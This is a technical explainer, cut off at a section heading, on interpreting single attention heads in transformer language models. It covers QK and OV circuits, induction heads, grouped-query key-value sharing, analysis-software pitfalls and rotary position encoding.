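# Interpreting single attention heads in models with shared keys and values and rotary position encoding

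## What an attention head computes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a neural network's weights and internal values to work out what the network computes. Much of their work on language models focuses on attention heads, small components that copy information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 Small (OpenAI, 2019) has 144 heads, and Llama 2 7B (Meta, 2023) has 1,024. Researchers developed the standard description of a head on models whose heads shared no weights. Many of those models encoded word order by adding a vector to each word's vector. Most open models now share some weights between heads, and many encode order by rotating vectors inside the head. Only part of the standard description still applies after these changes.

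### The residual stream and the head

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each position then has a running vector, the residual stream, with 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and adds its result back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits.

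*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. Most layers combine attention heads, which alone move information between positions, with a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately.

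A head has four matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Three of the matrices project it down to a much smaller space of $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions (64 in GPT-2 Small), which gives a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, scaled down by a constant: $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

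$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, projects the result back up to the width of the stream.

Textbooks usually describe a layer as concatenating the results of its heads and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the outputs. The heads of a layer therefore run independently, and the layer's contribution is the sum of their outputs.

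### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the last two steps gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \,(W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The four matrices appear only in two products. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it attends somewhere. Queries, keys and values are just intermediate results, so McCormick (2025) merges the query and key matrices into a single "pattern projection". Merging them makes sense because an analyst can apply any invertible change of coordinates to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys without changing any score. A single coordinate of a key vector therefore has no meaning by itself in these models.

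Both products are large but have low rank. In GPT-2 Small, $W_{QK}$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but it is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. The head can compare two positions along at most 64 directions of the residual stream and carry information between them along at most 64 directions.

Elhage and colleagues justify analysing the two circuits separately by considering what happens when attention patterns are fixed. If we run a model without MLPs, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, leaving aside normalisation. A head's only nonlinearity is therefore in how it computes its attention pattern.

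In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, this makes the weights directly readable. With $W_E$ for the embedding and $W_U$ for the unembedding, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ is a table with one score for each pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is a table of how much attending to one token raises or lowers each token's logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full, but an analyst can search for the large entries or compute summaries. Elhage and colleagues did both and found that most heads in their one-layer models copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. In one test for copying, 10 of 12 heads had OV tables with mostly positive eigenvalues. They regard the test as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can pass it and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

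The tables also predict mistakes. One of these heads raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK table relates the attended token only to the current one, and the OV table relates it only to the predicted one.

The single head therefore became a natural unit of analysis. It is a pair of low-rank matrices that are the same for every input, so an analyst can study them without running the model, and its output adds to that of the other heads. The usual formulas, however, ignore part of the normalisation that models apply to the stream before each read. They leave out one scaling factor per position, while the rest of that step folds into the neighbouring matrices. Scores for different query tokens are also hard to compare, because the softmax normalises each query separately.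 Finally, one head can do several jobs. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into orthogonal directions by singular value decomposition and reports that well-known heads, such as the "name movers" that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, contain several overlapping subfunctions.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

From the second layer on, $x_i$ contains the outputs of heads in earlier layers as well as the token's embedding, so a head can use their results. The best-known example involves two heads.

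A previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text has contained A followed by B and now reaches A again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, if the tokeniser splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has occurred once, the head raises the probability of "urs" when the text reaches a second "D".

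1. In an early layer, the previous-token head at "urs" attends to the first "D" and writes information about it into the stream at "urs". That position now holds its own token and, in a different subspace, the token before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's key matrix reads the token-before part of the stream, while its query matrix reads the current token. The query at the second "D" matches the key at "urs".
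3. The induction head attends to "urs", and its OV circuit copies "urs" to the current position and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the first two steps K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. It shows up in the algebra. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one step back, the stream at $j$ contains $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{j-1}$, and the later head's score, up to the scaling constant, gains the term

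$$x_i^\top \, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, x_{j-1}$$

which is large when the current token equals the token before $j$. When the context has no earlier copy, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and writes next to nothing. A token that receives attention in this idle way is an attention sink. To keep sinks from dominating the picture, Elhage and colleagues also plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which tends to be small at such tokens.

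*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tested its account of induction heads on a two-layer, attention-only model. The input was random tokens repeated three times, so the heads could not rely on the statistics of ordinary text, and they still attended where the account predicted. In every induction head, both the matching term and the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, also as predicted. A later correction reported that a software bug had distorted the paper's chart of which heads feed into which. The corrected chart still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

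An induction head's attention pattern depends on another head in another layer, but the pattern doesn't show this. To find such dependencies, researchers intervene on the running model. In ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with a neutral value such as zero or an average, and see what changes. In activation patching, they replace an internal value with the one the model computed on a different input, to see which part of the behaviour depends on that value.

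### Position as an added vector

Nothing in the formulas so far tells a head where a token stands. GPT-2 supplies this at the input: it has a learned vector $p_i$ for every position and adds it to the token's embedding $e_i$, so the stream starts out as $x_i = e_i + p_i$. In the first layer, again ignoring normalisation, the score then splits into four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}_{\text{position–position}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{mixed}}$$

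The content–content term does not depend on the positions of the two tokens. A head is positional if its scores come almost entirely from the position–position term, which is the same for every text, and an analyst can identify such a head from its weights.

Deeper in the model, position and content are no longer given separately. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2024, first released in 2023), Song and Zhong separate them by averaging. They run thousands of texts through a model and, for each layer and position $t$, take the mean stream vector across all texts. Subtracting the overall mean leaves a vector $\mathbf{pos}_t$, the part of the stream that depends on position alone. They count whatever remains in a particular text as content. Each score then splits into the same four terms at any layer.

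In GPT-2 the positional part is substantial and simple. It occupies about 11 dimensions out of 768, varies smoothly with $t$, and is nearly orthogonal to the average vectors of the texts. Song and Zhong used the split to explain three attention patterns associated with induction:

- For attention to neighbouring tokens, the position–position term dominates.
- For attention to earlier copies of the current token, the content–content term dominates.
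- For attention to the token after an earlier copy, the induction pattern proper, the content–content term dominates as well.

Induction heads match tokens rather than memorise distances. An induction head matches on the identity of the preceding token, which is in the stream only because a positional head had moved it there. The split between content and positional heads therefore classifies a head relative to what the stream already holds at its layer.

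Song and Zhong also suggest why so many heads attend locally. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term peaks at the current token for over 80% of positions. Since the positional vectors change smoothly, the tokens just before it get high scores too. This evidence is limited, partly because the three patterns are selected examples. Averaging also captures only the part of position that is the same in every text, so any interaction between a token and its position is counted as content.

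Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, goes further in a narrower setting, the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Normalisation gets in the way of an exact split even there, because the scaling factor depends on token and position together. Gibson therefore approximates each key as a content part plus a position part. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the attention from position $n$ to position $i$ becomes

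$$A_{n,i} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{n,i} \cdot \text{content}(t_i)}{\sum_{j \le n} \text{pos}_{n,j} \cdot \text{content}(t_j)}$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. The factor $\text{pos}_{n,i}$ is the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern it would have if all the tokens were identical. The content factor then raises or lowers the weight of particular tokens. Both factors also depend on the current token, though Gibson found that the kernel does so only weakly. Across the six heads Gibson studied, on 100 texts, the approximation typically misplaced about 5% of the attention.

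The kernels in that layer come in three shapes. Some heads concentrate on nearby positions, some spread attention almost evenly over the whole text, and some decay slowly with distance. The six heads Gibson studied are of the third kind. Because these heads average over many tokens and depend little on which tokens those are, their softmax denominators stay fairly stable, and Gibson could replace their combined output with a weighted sum over the surrounding text. Working mostly from the weights, Gibson then used this sum to find neurons that respond to the type of text, including one that separates Commonwealth from American spelling. The method depends on the heads being in the first layer, where each key is a function of one token and one position.

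The positional part of the additive split is much smaller in newer models. Song and Zhong measured its size relative to the whole stream (by largest singular value, averaged over layers, on web text) and got 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 has no position vectors in its input. It applies position to the queries and keys inside each head, where a method that decomposes the stream will miss it.

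### Sharing and rotation

Two changes separate GPT-2's heads from those of most current open models.

Query heads can share keys and values to save memory, since the model then has fewer of them to store. A model that generates text one token at a time stores the keys and values of all previous tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text, and Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, count it among the main pressures that have driven attention design. In multi-head attention (MHA), which GPT-2 uses, every query head has its own key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention (GQA), which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023, each group of query heads shares one pair of these matrices, called a KV head. Multi-query attention (MQA) is the extreme case, with a single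 KV head per layer.

Sharing keys and values between query heads saves a lot of memory. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models, lists a 33-billion-parameter coding model with 52 layers, each with 56 query heads and 8 KV heads. Its cache takes 208 KiB per token, or 104 GiB at its full context of 524,288 tokens. With 56 KV heads per layer, it would take seven times as much, 728 GiB. The loss in quality seems to be small. Raschka cites comparisons in the original GQA paper and the Llama 2 paper in which grouped models did about as well as ordinary ones.

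The second change is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the offset, the distance between the two tokens. GPT-2 has to learn relative distance from a table of absolute positions, which ends at the model's maximum context length. RoPE needs no table and adds nothing to the residual stream, which leaves the stream's dimensions free for other uses. Elhage and colleagues' toy models also kept position vectors out of the stream, adding them only when computing queries and keys. Without position vectors in the stream, a model can't use an alternative construction of induction heads, available to GPT-2, that does arithmetic on those vectors.

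### What current models use

In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts 138 gallery entries as of late 2026. Of these, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, including the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and MiniMax models. Another 36, including DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values. Only four still use classic multi-head attention: GPT-2 XL, two 7B OLMo models and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B. Raschka counts entries rather than model families, so developers with many entries affect the totals more.

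Position is less uniform than the popularity of RoPE suggests. Several recent models rotate only part of each head, or use no position encoding at all in some layers (NoPE). The gallery's cards give an idea of the spread:

| Model | Keys and values | Position in the softmax layers | Softmax attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | one set per head | vector added to the embedding | 12 of 12 |
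| Qwen3-30B-A3B | grouped | RoPE | 48 of 48 |
| Muse Spark Open | grouped | RoPE in 46 short-range layers, none in 16 global ones | 62 of 62 |
| Marin Mochi | grouped | RoPE on half of each head in 36 short-range layers, none in 12 global ones | 48 of 48 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | grouped | learned bias for each relative position | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | grouped | RoPE on part of each head | 16 of 64 |
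| Kimi K3 | latent | none | 24 of 93 |

The last two rows show a further complication, which is that some models have layers with no attention pattern of the kind described above. In 23 of the 138 entries, some layers use "linear attention" or similar recurrent designs, with names such as DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Another nine entries use recurrent layers of the Mamba or mLSTM type. As Tan and colleagues explain, such layers compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size, from which the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens. They have no softmax over earlier positions, and so produce no attention pattern. The strongest models still use softmax retrieval. In a comparison of 11 leading open-weight models, closed on 22 September 2026, Tan and colleagues found that explicit retrieval of tokens still plays a persistent role. But in Qwen3.8-27B only one layer in four does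 this, and the QK circuit as Elhage and colleagues defined it does not apply to the other three.

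## Heads that share keys and values

A query head in a grouped model still has one QK circuit and one OV circuit, but it shares the key matrix in the first and the value matrix in the second with the other heads in its group. Raschka remarks that grouped attention keeps "the same mental model of attention", which is right for one head in a forward pass on one text. That mental model needs changing when an analyst edits a key, compares two heads or traces what one layer passes to the next.

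### One notation for three designs

Let a layer have $H$ query heads and $G$ KV heads, and write $g(h)$ for the KV head that query head $h$ uses. The two circuits of head $h$ are

$$W_{QK}^{(h)} = \big(W_Q^{(h)}\big)^\top W_K^{(g(h))}, \qquad W_{OV}^{(h)} = W_O^{(h)}\, W_V^{(g(h))}$$

With $H$ query heads and $G$ key-value (KV) heads, multi-head attention (MHA) is the case $G = H$ and multi-query attention (MQA) is the case $G = 1$. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) puts the number of KV heads in the name, so GQA-8 has eight. Most of these models also rotate queries and keys by position, but the rotation is the same for every head in a layer and does not affect what the heads share.

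Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads in each layer, so each group has six query heads. Counting from zero, query heads 0 to 5 use KV head 0 and query heads 6 to 11 use KV head 1. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) report the counts for three larger models that also take images in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B have 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, or seven query heads per group. Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, or four query heads per group.

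*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives general formulas for the size of each design. The table shows the results for one layer with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B (a 1,536-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional heads), without bias terms.

| Design | Query heads | KV heads | Numbers cached per token | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 12 | 12 | 3,072 | 9.4 million |
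| GQA, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 512 | 5.5 million |
| MQA | 12 | 1 | 256 | 5.1 million |

Zhang and colleagues also write the three designs as one expression. Stack the keys that all $H$ heads use for token $t$ into a matrix with one row per head. Then

$$K_t = \sum_{g} \text{mask}_g \otimes k_t^{(g)}$$

where $k_t^{(g)}$ is the key from KV head $g$, $\text{mask}_g$ has a one for each query head in the group and zeros elsewhere, and $\otimes$ is the outer product. With eight query heads in two groups, the first mask is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The matrix has eight rows, but only two of them can differ, so its rank is at most 2. Under MHA it could be 8.

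### What a group shares

The heads in a group share only their keys and values. Each head has its own query, attention pattern and output matrix.

The shared key matrix limits which features of a token the heads in the group can attend to. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it maps 1,536 dimensions to 128, so it responds to at most 128 dimensions of the residual stream and discards at least 1,408. If $u$ is a discarded direction, so that $W_K^{(g)} u = 0$, then $W_{QK}^{(h)} u = 0$ for every head in the group, whatever its query matrix. For example, if an earlier layer uses $u$ to mark tokens inside quotation marks, none of the six heads can attend to tokens based on that mark, though a head in the other group might. The layer's two key matrices together respond to at most 256 dimensions, while twelve separate key matrices could cover all 1,536.

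Within the 128 directions, the heads can differ because each has its own query matrix. Each can respond to different features of the current token and produce a different query from them. Two heads can even weight the same key feature with opposite signs, so that the feature raises a token's attention score in one head and lowers it in the other.

All heads in the group also average the same value vectors, with different weights, and each writes its average through its own output matrix. One head might write a name's identity in a direction that raises that name's logit, and another might write it where a later layer uses it as a key. Neither can carry a feature that $W_V^{(g)}$ discards. If two heads in a group have the same pattern on some input, their averages $r_i$ are identical and their joint output is $(W_O^{(1)} + W_O^{(2)})\,r_i$, which one head could have produced. Two MHA heads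 with the same pattern can still carry different information.

Qwen2.5 also adds a constant vector, or bias, to each query, key and value. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, work out how these biases affect the score without rotation. The product expands into four terms, two of which are the same for every attended token and so cancel in the softmax. The other two are the usual QK term and $\big(b_Q^{(h)}\big)^\top W_K^{(g)} x_j$, which depends on the attended token but not on the current one, so the head favors some tokens over others whatever the current token is. This preference is specific to the head because the query bias is, but it also depends on the key matrix that the group shares. An analyst who studies only the product $W_{QK}^{(h)}$ will miss it.

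### A worked example

In a small example, a group of two query heads can attend to two earlier tokens, A and B. The residual stream has three dimensions, with $x_A = (1, 0, a)$ and $x_B = (0, 1, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers. The shared key matrix and the shared value matrix both keep only the first two coordinates. The key and value for A are therefore both $(1,0)$, and the key and value for B are both $(0,1)$.

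Let head 1 have the query $(4,0)$ and head 2 the query $(0,4)$, and leave out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Head 1 gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0, so its attention to A is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} = 0.982$$

and its attention to B is 0.018. For head 2 the weights are the other way round. Two heads with identical keys thus attend to different tokens almost exclusively.

Now change the key of A to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the value of A to $(3, 0)$, or both:

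| Change | Head 1, attention to A / B | Head 2, attention to A / B | Head 1, averaged value | Head 2, averaged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 / 0.018 | 0.018 / 0.982 | (0.982, 0.018) | (0.018, 0.982) |
| Key of A | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.119 / 0.881 | (0.881, 0.119) | (0.119, 0.881) |
| Value of A | 0.982 / 0.018 | 0.018 / 0.982 | (2.946, 0.018) | (0.054, 0.982) |
| Both | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.119 / 0.881 | (2.642, 0.119) | (0.358, 0.881) |

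Both heads' averages change in every case, though not always by much. The new value triples A's contribution to head 1's average, but head 2 hardly attends to A, so its average changes by only 0.036. In general, changing a token's value by $\Delta v$ changes each head's average by $\Delta v$ times that head's attention to the token.

Changing a shared key can affect one head's attention and leave another's unchanged. If the key of A became $(1,1)$, head 1 would still give A a score of 4 and its attention would stay the same, while head 2 would split its attention evenly. The score changes by the dot product of the head's query with the change in the key, which is 0 for head 1 and 4 for head 2. So if an edit to a key leaves one head's attention unchanged, that does not show that the edit was confined to some other head.

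Changing head 1's query to $(0,4)$ reverses its pattern but doesn't affect head 2. Raising $a$ from 0 to 100 affects neither head, because both shared matrices discard the third coordinate.

### Composition between layers

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an earlier head can affect a later one. Its output can enter the later head's queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition, as in induction heads) or its values (V-composition). Call the earlier head $a$. It adds $W_O^{(a)} r^{(a)}$ to the stream, so the matrices that connect it to the later layer are

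$$\text{Q: } W_Q^{(h)} W_O^{(a)} \qquad\quad \text{K: } W_K^{(g)} W_O^{(a)} \qquad\quad \text{V: } W_V^{(g)} W_O^{(a)}$$

A query connection runs from an earlier head to a single later head, while a key or value connection runs to a KV head and so reaches every head in its group. Between two layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B there are 12 × 12 = 144 query connections, 12 × 2 = 24 key connections and 24 value connections. With MHA there would be 144 of each. Each earlier head still has its own output matrix, so only the heads in the later layer share these connections.

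For an induction head, the term that matches the current token against the token before $j$ becomes, up to scaling,

$$x_i^\top \big(W_Q^{(h)}\big)^\top \Big[\, W_K^{(g)}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1} \Big]$$

All six heads in the group share the same keys, so if one of them is an induction head, the keys of the other five also contain the identity of the preceding token. Whether those heads use this information depends on their queries. One might use it to attend to whatever follows a comma, and another might not use it. The claim that the previous-token head feeds KV head 0 therefore applies to the whole group, while the claim that head 3 is an induction head also describes head 3's own query and output matrices.

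This affects how to read maps of which heads feed into which. Elhage and colleagues score K-composition by the size of the combined matrix relative to its parts,

$$\frac{\big\| W_{QK}^{(h)}\, W_{OV}^{(a)} \big\|_F}{\big\| W_{QK}^{(h)} \big\|_F\; \big\| W_{OV}^{(a)} \big\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In a grouped model the numerator contains $W_K^{(g)} W_O^{(a)}$ for all six heads. Six high scores in one group may therefore come from a single strong connection, and shouldn't count as six findings. Scores for Q-composition do not have this problem on the receiving side, because each $W_Q^{(h)}$ is separate.

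### Copies in analysis software

Research software tends to hide the sharing. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and editing the internals of language models, stores key and value weights with one entry per KV head. According to the documentation of its grouped module, *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, the library expands these weights on request, so the user sees one entry per query head. A request for the key matrices of a Qwen2.5-1.5B layer therefore returns 12, which are two matrices repeated six times each.

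Ordinary model code makes similar copies while it runs. Hugging Face's *update gqa impl*, a code change to one hosted model, includes the `repeat_kv` function from the company's Llama code. This function expands the keys and values to match the number of query heads before the model computes scores. It repeats each entry in place, giving the order 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 rather than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so consecutive heads form a group.

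The copies let code written for MHA work unchanged, but they also lead to mistakes. Comparing key matrices across heads will show perfect similarity within each group, which is due to the architecture and not learned by the model. An average over the 12 apparent matrices includes only two independent ones.

Interventions need more care because the same line of analysis code can run two different experiments, depending on a TransformerLens setting called `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`. The setting appears in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/*, a listing of the library's source code. When it is off, researchers read or replace the shared values, of which Qwen2.5-1.5B has two per token, so zeroing entry 0 removes the values of six heads. When it is on, each of the 12 heads has its own copy, and zeroing entry 0 removes the values of only one head. Changing one head's copy is a legitimate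 way to isolate the path through that head, but no change to the residual stream could produce the same result, because it would affect all six copies in the same way.

Gradients, which show how a small change to a weight would affect the model's loss $L$, need the same care. If $\widetilde W_K^{(h)}$ is the copy that head $h$ uses, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K^{(g)}} = \sum_{h:\; g(h) = g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \widetilde W_K^{(h)}}$$

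Training updates the shared matrix using the sum of the gradients for each head's copy. Two heads can have large gradients that cancel, leaving the matrix unchanged.

Copies of shared key and value weights can diverge if they are trained separately. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted some heads of Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention. They gave each converted head its own copy of the shared key and value weights, then trained the new layers. The copies started out identical, so any later difference between them had to come from this training.

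### Where sharing came from, and what it costs

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed MQA to make generation faster. In training, a model processes all positions of a text at once. In generation it has to load the whole KV cache from memory for every new token. Shazeer calculated that the ratio of memory access to arithmetic grows as

$$\frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b}$$

for $n$ tokens, a stream of width $d$ and $b$ texts processed together. Hardware can often do arithmetic about a hundred times faster than it can load data, so a ratio near 1 leaves most of the processor idle. Larger batches reduce $1/b$. To reduce $n/d$, Shazeer removed the head index from the keys and values and kept it for the queries and outputs, which divides that term by the number of heads.

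Shazeer tested this on a six-layer English-to-German translation model with eight heads of 128 dimensions each. Decoder time per generated token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set. He also trained models that saved memory by having fewer or smaller heads, and widened the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter count equal across all models. The model with one head of 128 dimensions and the model with eight heads of 16 dimensions each both scored 25.8.

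For interpretability, the informative comparison is with the single-head model, which has one set of keys and values, like the MQA model, but only one query matrix. It scored 0.9 points below ordinary MHA, and going from one query head to eight over a single set of keys and values recovered 0.7 of those points. This suggests that heads with shared keys compute different and useful things, at least in a small translation model with one reported score per design.

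Ainslie and colleagues found MQA less reliable in larger models. When they trained T5-Large with it from scratch, the loss spiked often, and the models diverged as soon as they fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs. They proposed GQA as a compromise, along with a cheap way to get there from an existing MHA model. They average the key matrices of the heads in each new group, do the same with the value matrices, and continue pre-training for 5% of the original steps. For T5-XXL the results, averaged over summarisation, translation and question answering, were:

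| Model | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| GQA with 8 KV heads | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| MQA | 46.6 | 0.24 |

Averaging worked better than keeping one of the original heads, and both worked better than starting from random matrices. Ainslie and colleagues think this is because averaging preserves the most information from the trained model. It still disturbs each head a good deal. If a group has $m$ heads, then just after conversion the QK circuit of head $h$ is

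$$\frac{1}{m}\, W_{QK}^{(h)} + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{h' \neq h} \big(W_Q^{(h)}\big)^\top W_K^{(h')}$$

where the sum runs over the other heads in the group. Its own circuit survives at a fraction $1/m$ of its strength, and the remaining terms pair its queries with keys it never trained with. T5-XXL has 64 heads, so $m$ is 8 for GQA-8 and 64 for MQA. This fits the observation that the GQA model performed reasonably straight after conversion, while the MQA model was not useful until it had trained further. It also means that labels don't carry over automatically. If an analyst has identified an induction head in an MHA model, the head with the same number in the converted model needs a fresh test. Ainslie and colleagues measured task performance only, and did not look at individual heads.

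They also did not compare their converted models with grouped models trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained all three designs from scratch on 50 billion tokens each, adjusting the number of heads so that the parameter counts matched. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 50.1% for MHA, 50.4% for GQA and 50.4% for MQA at 353 million parameters, and 52.5%, 52.3% and 52.1% at 773 million. The differences are small, and MHA scored lowest at the smaller size but highest at the larger, so sharing seems to do little harm to accuracy at this scale, provided that the saved parameters are used for more heads.

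### Heads that overlap without sharing

One reason the cost is low may be that separate heads already use much the same key features. Cordonnier and colleagues looked for such overlap in BERT-base, an MHA model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer. They first point out that the query or key matrices of two heads are the wrong things to compare, since two heads can differ only by a change of coordinates that leaves every score the same. (They add that two such heads could have key matrices with unrelated column spaces. That is a slip, since an invertible change of coordinates within the head does not alter the subspace that its key matrix responds to.)

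Cordonnier and colleagues compared products of query and key matrices. The product for a single head was not low-rank on average, so most heads used most of their 64 dimensions. They then joined the query matrices of all heads in a layer, joined the key matrices in the same way, and multiplied the two. One third of the dimensions captured almost all the energy of the result (the sum of its squared singular values). They conclude that heads learn to use the same subspaces.

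The measurement alone doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the product of the joined matrices is the sum of the heads' QK circuits. A sum can be concentrated in few directions because a few heads have much larger weights than the rest, or because parts of different heads cancel. They also give more direct evidence from a layer they designed, in which all heads share query and key projections and each head only reweights the shared dimensions. In their experiments, this layer reached the same accuracy with query and key projections a quarter of the usual size.

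Like GQA, the design shares keys between heads, but it also shares query projections and gives each head its own value matrix. The results therefore support sharing keys but do not show whether heads can share values without loss.

### Whether sharing makes analysis easier

Liu and colleagues argue that GQA "greatly simplifies the analysis of attention heads and visual representations", because there are fewer keys and values to examine. This holds for their own study, which examined the keys and values at image positions to find out what a language model stores about an image. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has 28 layers with 4 KV heads each, so there were 112 sets of values to test. There would have been 784 if each query head had its own KV head.

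They used the value vectors directly for tasks such as outlining an object or finding matching points in two photographs. With the best set of values, they found 46.1% of matching points, against 36.9% with the image vectors that enter the language model. They also measured how much each key varies over 1,000 photographs and found that 42 of the 112 keys hardly depend on the image. For questions of this kind, having fewer sets of keys and values than heads saves work without losing information, because all seven heads that share a value vector use the same one.

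The claim does not cover what the heads do with the stored information. Each layer of LLaVA-OneVision-7B still has 28 attention patterns and 28 output matrices. Testing a value vector shows what seven heads could carry, but not which of them attend to the image or where they write the result. Liu and colleagues make the claim in an appendix, as one of two advantages of working with grouped models, and did not compare the effort with that for an MHA model. Sharing adds a step for an analyst who wants to explain one query head, because any explanation that involves its keys or values also has to account for the other heads in the group.

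## Heads that rotate queries and keys by position

Each query head still has one QK circuit when keys and values are shared. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) gives the head a different QK circuit for every offset, so the same two tokens can match well when they are six positions apart and badly when they are three apart. The rotation is the same for every head in a layer, so it is enough to derive the circuits for one head.

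### One rotary plane

Take a head with only two dimensions, so that each query and each key is an arrow in a plane. RoPE turns the arrow at position $i$ by the angle $i\theta$, where the frequency $\theta$ is a fixed number of radians per token. The matrix for a turn by an angle $a$ is

$$\rho(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a & -\sin a \\ \sin a & \cos a \end{pmatrix}$$

With the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, the score before scaling is

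$$\big(\rho(i\theta)\, q_i\big)^\top \big(\rho(j\theta)\, k_j\big) = q_i^\top\, \rho\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k_j$$

The attention score depends on positions $i$ and $j$ only through their offset $\Delta = i - j$, because the transpose of a rotation is a rotation by the same angle in the opposite direction, and two successive rotations equal a single rotation by the sum of their angles.

Lengths and angles give a more useful form of the same result. Let the query have length $|q|$ and angle $\alpha$, and the key length $|k|$ and angle $\beta$. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and moves the angles to $\alpha + i\theta$ and $\beta + j\theta$. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

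$$\text{score} = |q|\,|k|\,\cos(\theta\Delta + \alpha - \beta)$$

For example, let $\theta = 1$, with a query of length 2 at angle 0.5 and a key of length 3 at angle 0.2. At positions 10 and 7 the rotated angles are 10.5 and 7.2, and the score is $6\cos(3.3) = -5.92$. At positions 110 and 107 the angles are 110.5 and 107.2, which still differ by 3.3, so the score is the same. If the key moves from position 7 to position 4, the score becomes $6\cos(6.3) = 6.00$, although neither token has changed.

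### Many planes at different speeds

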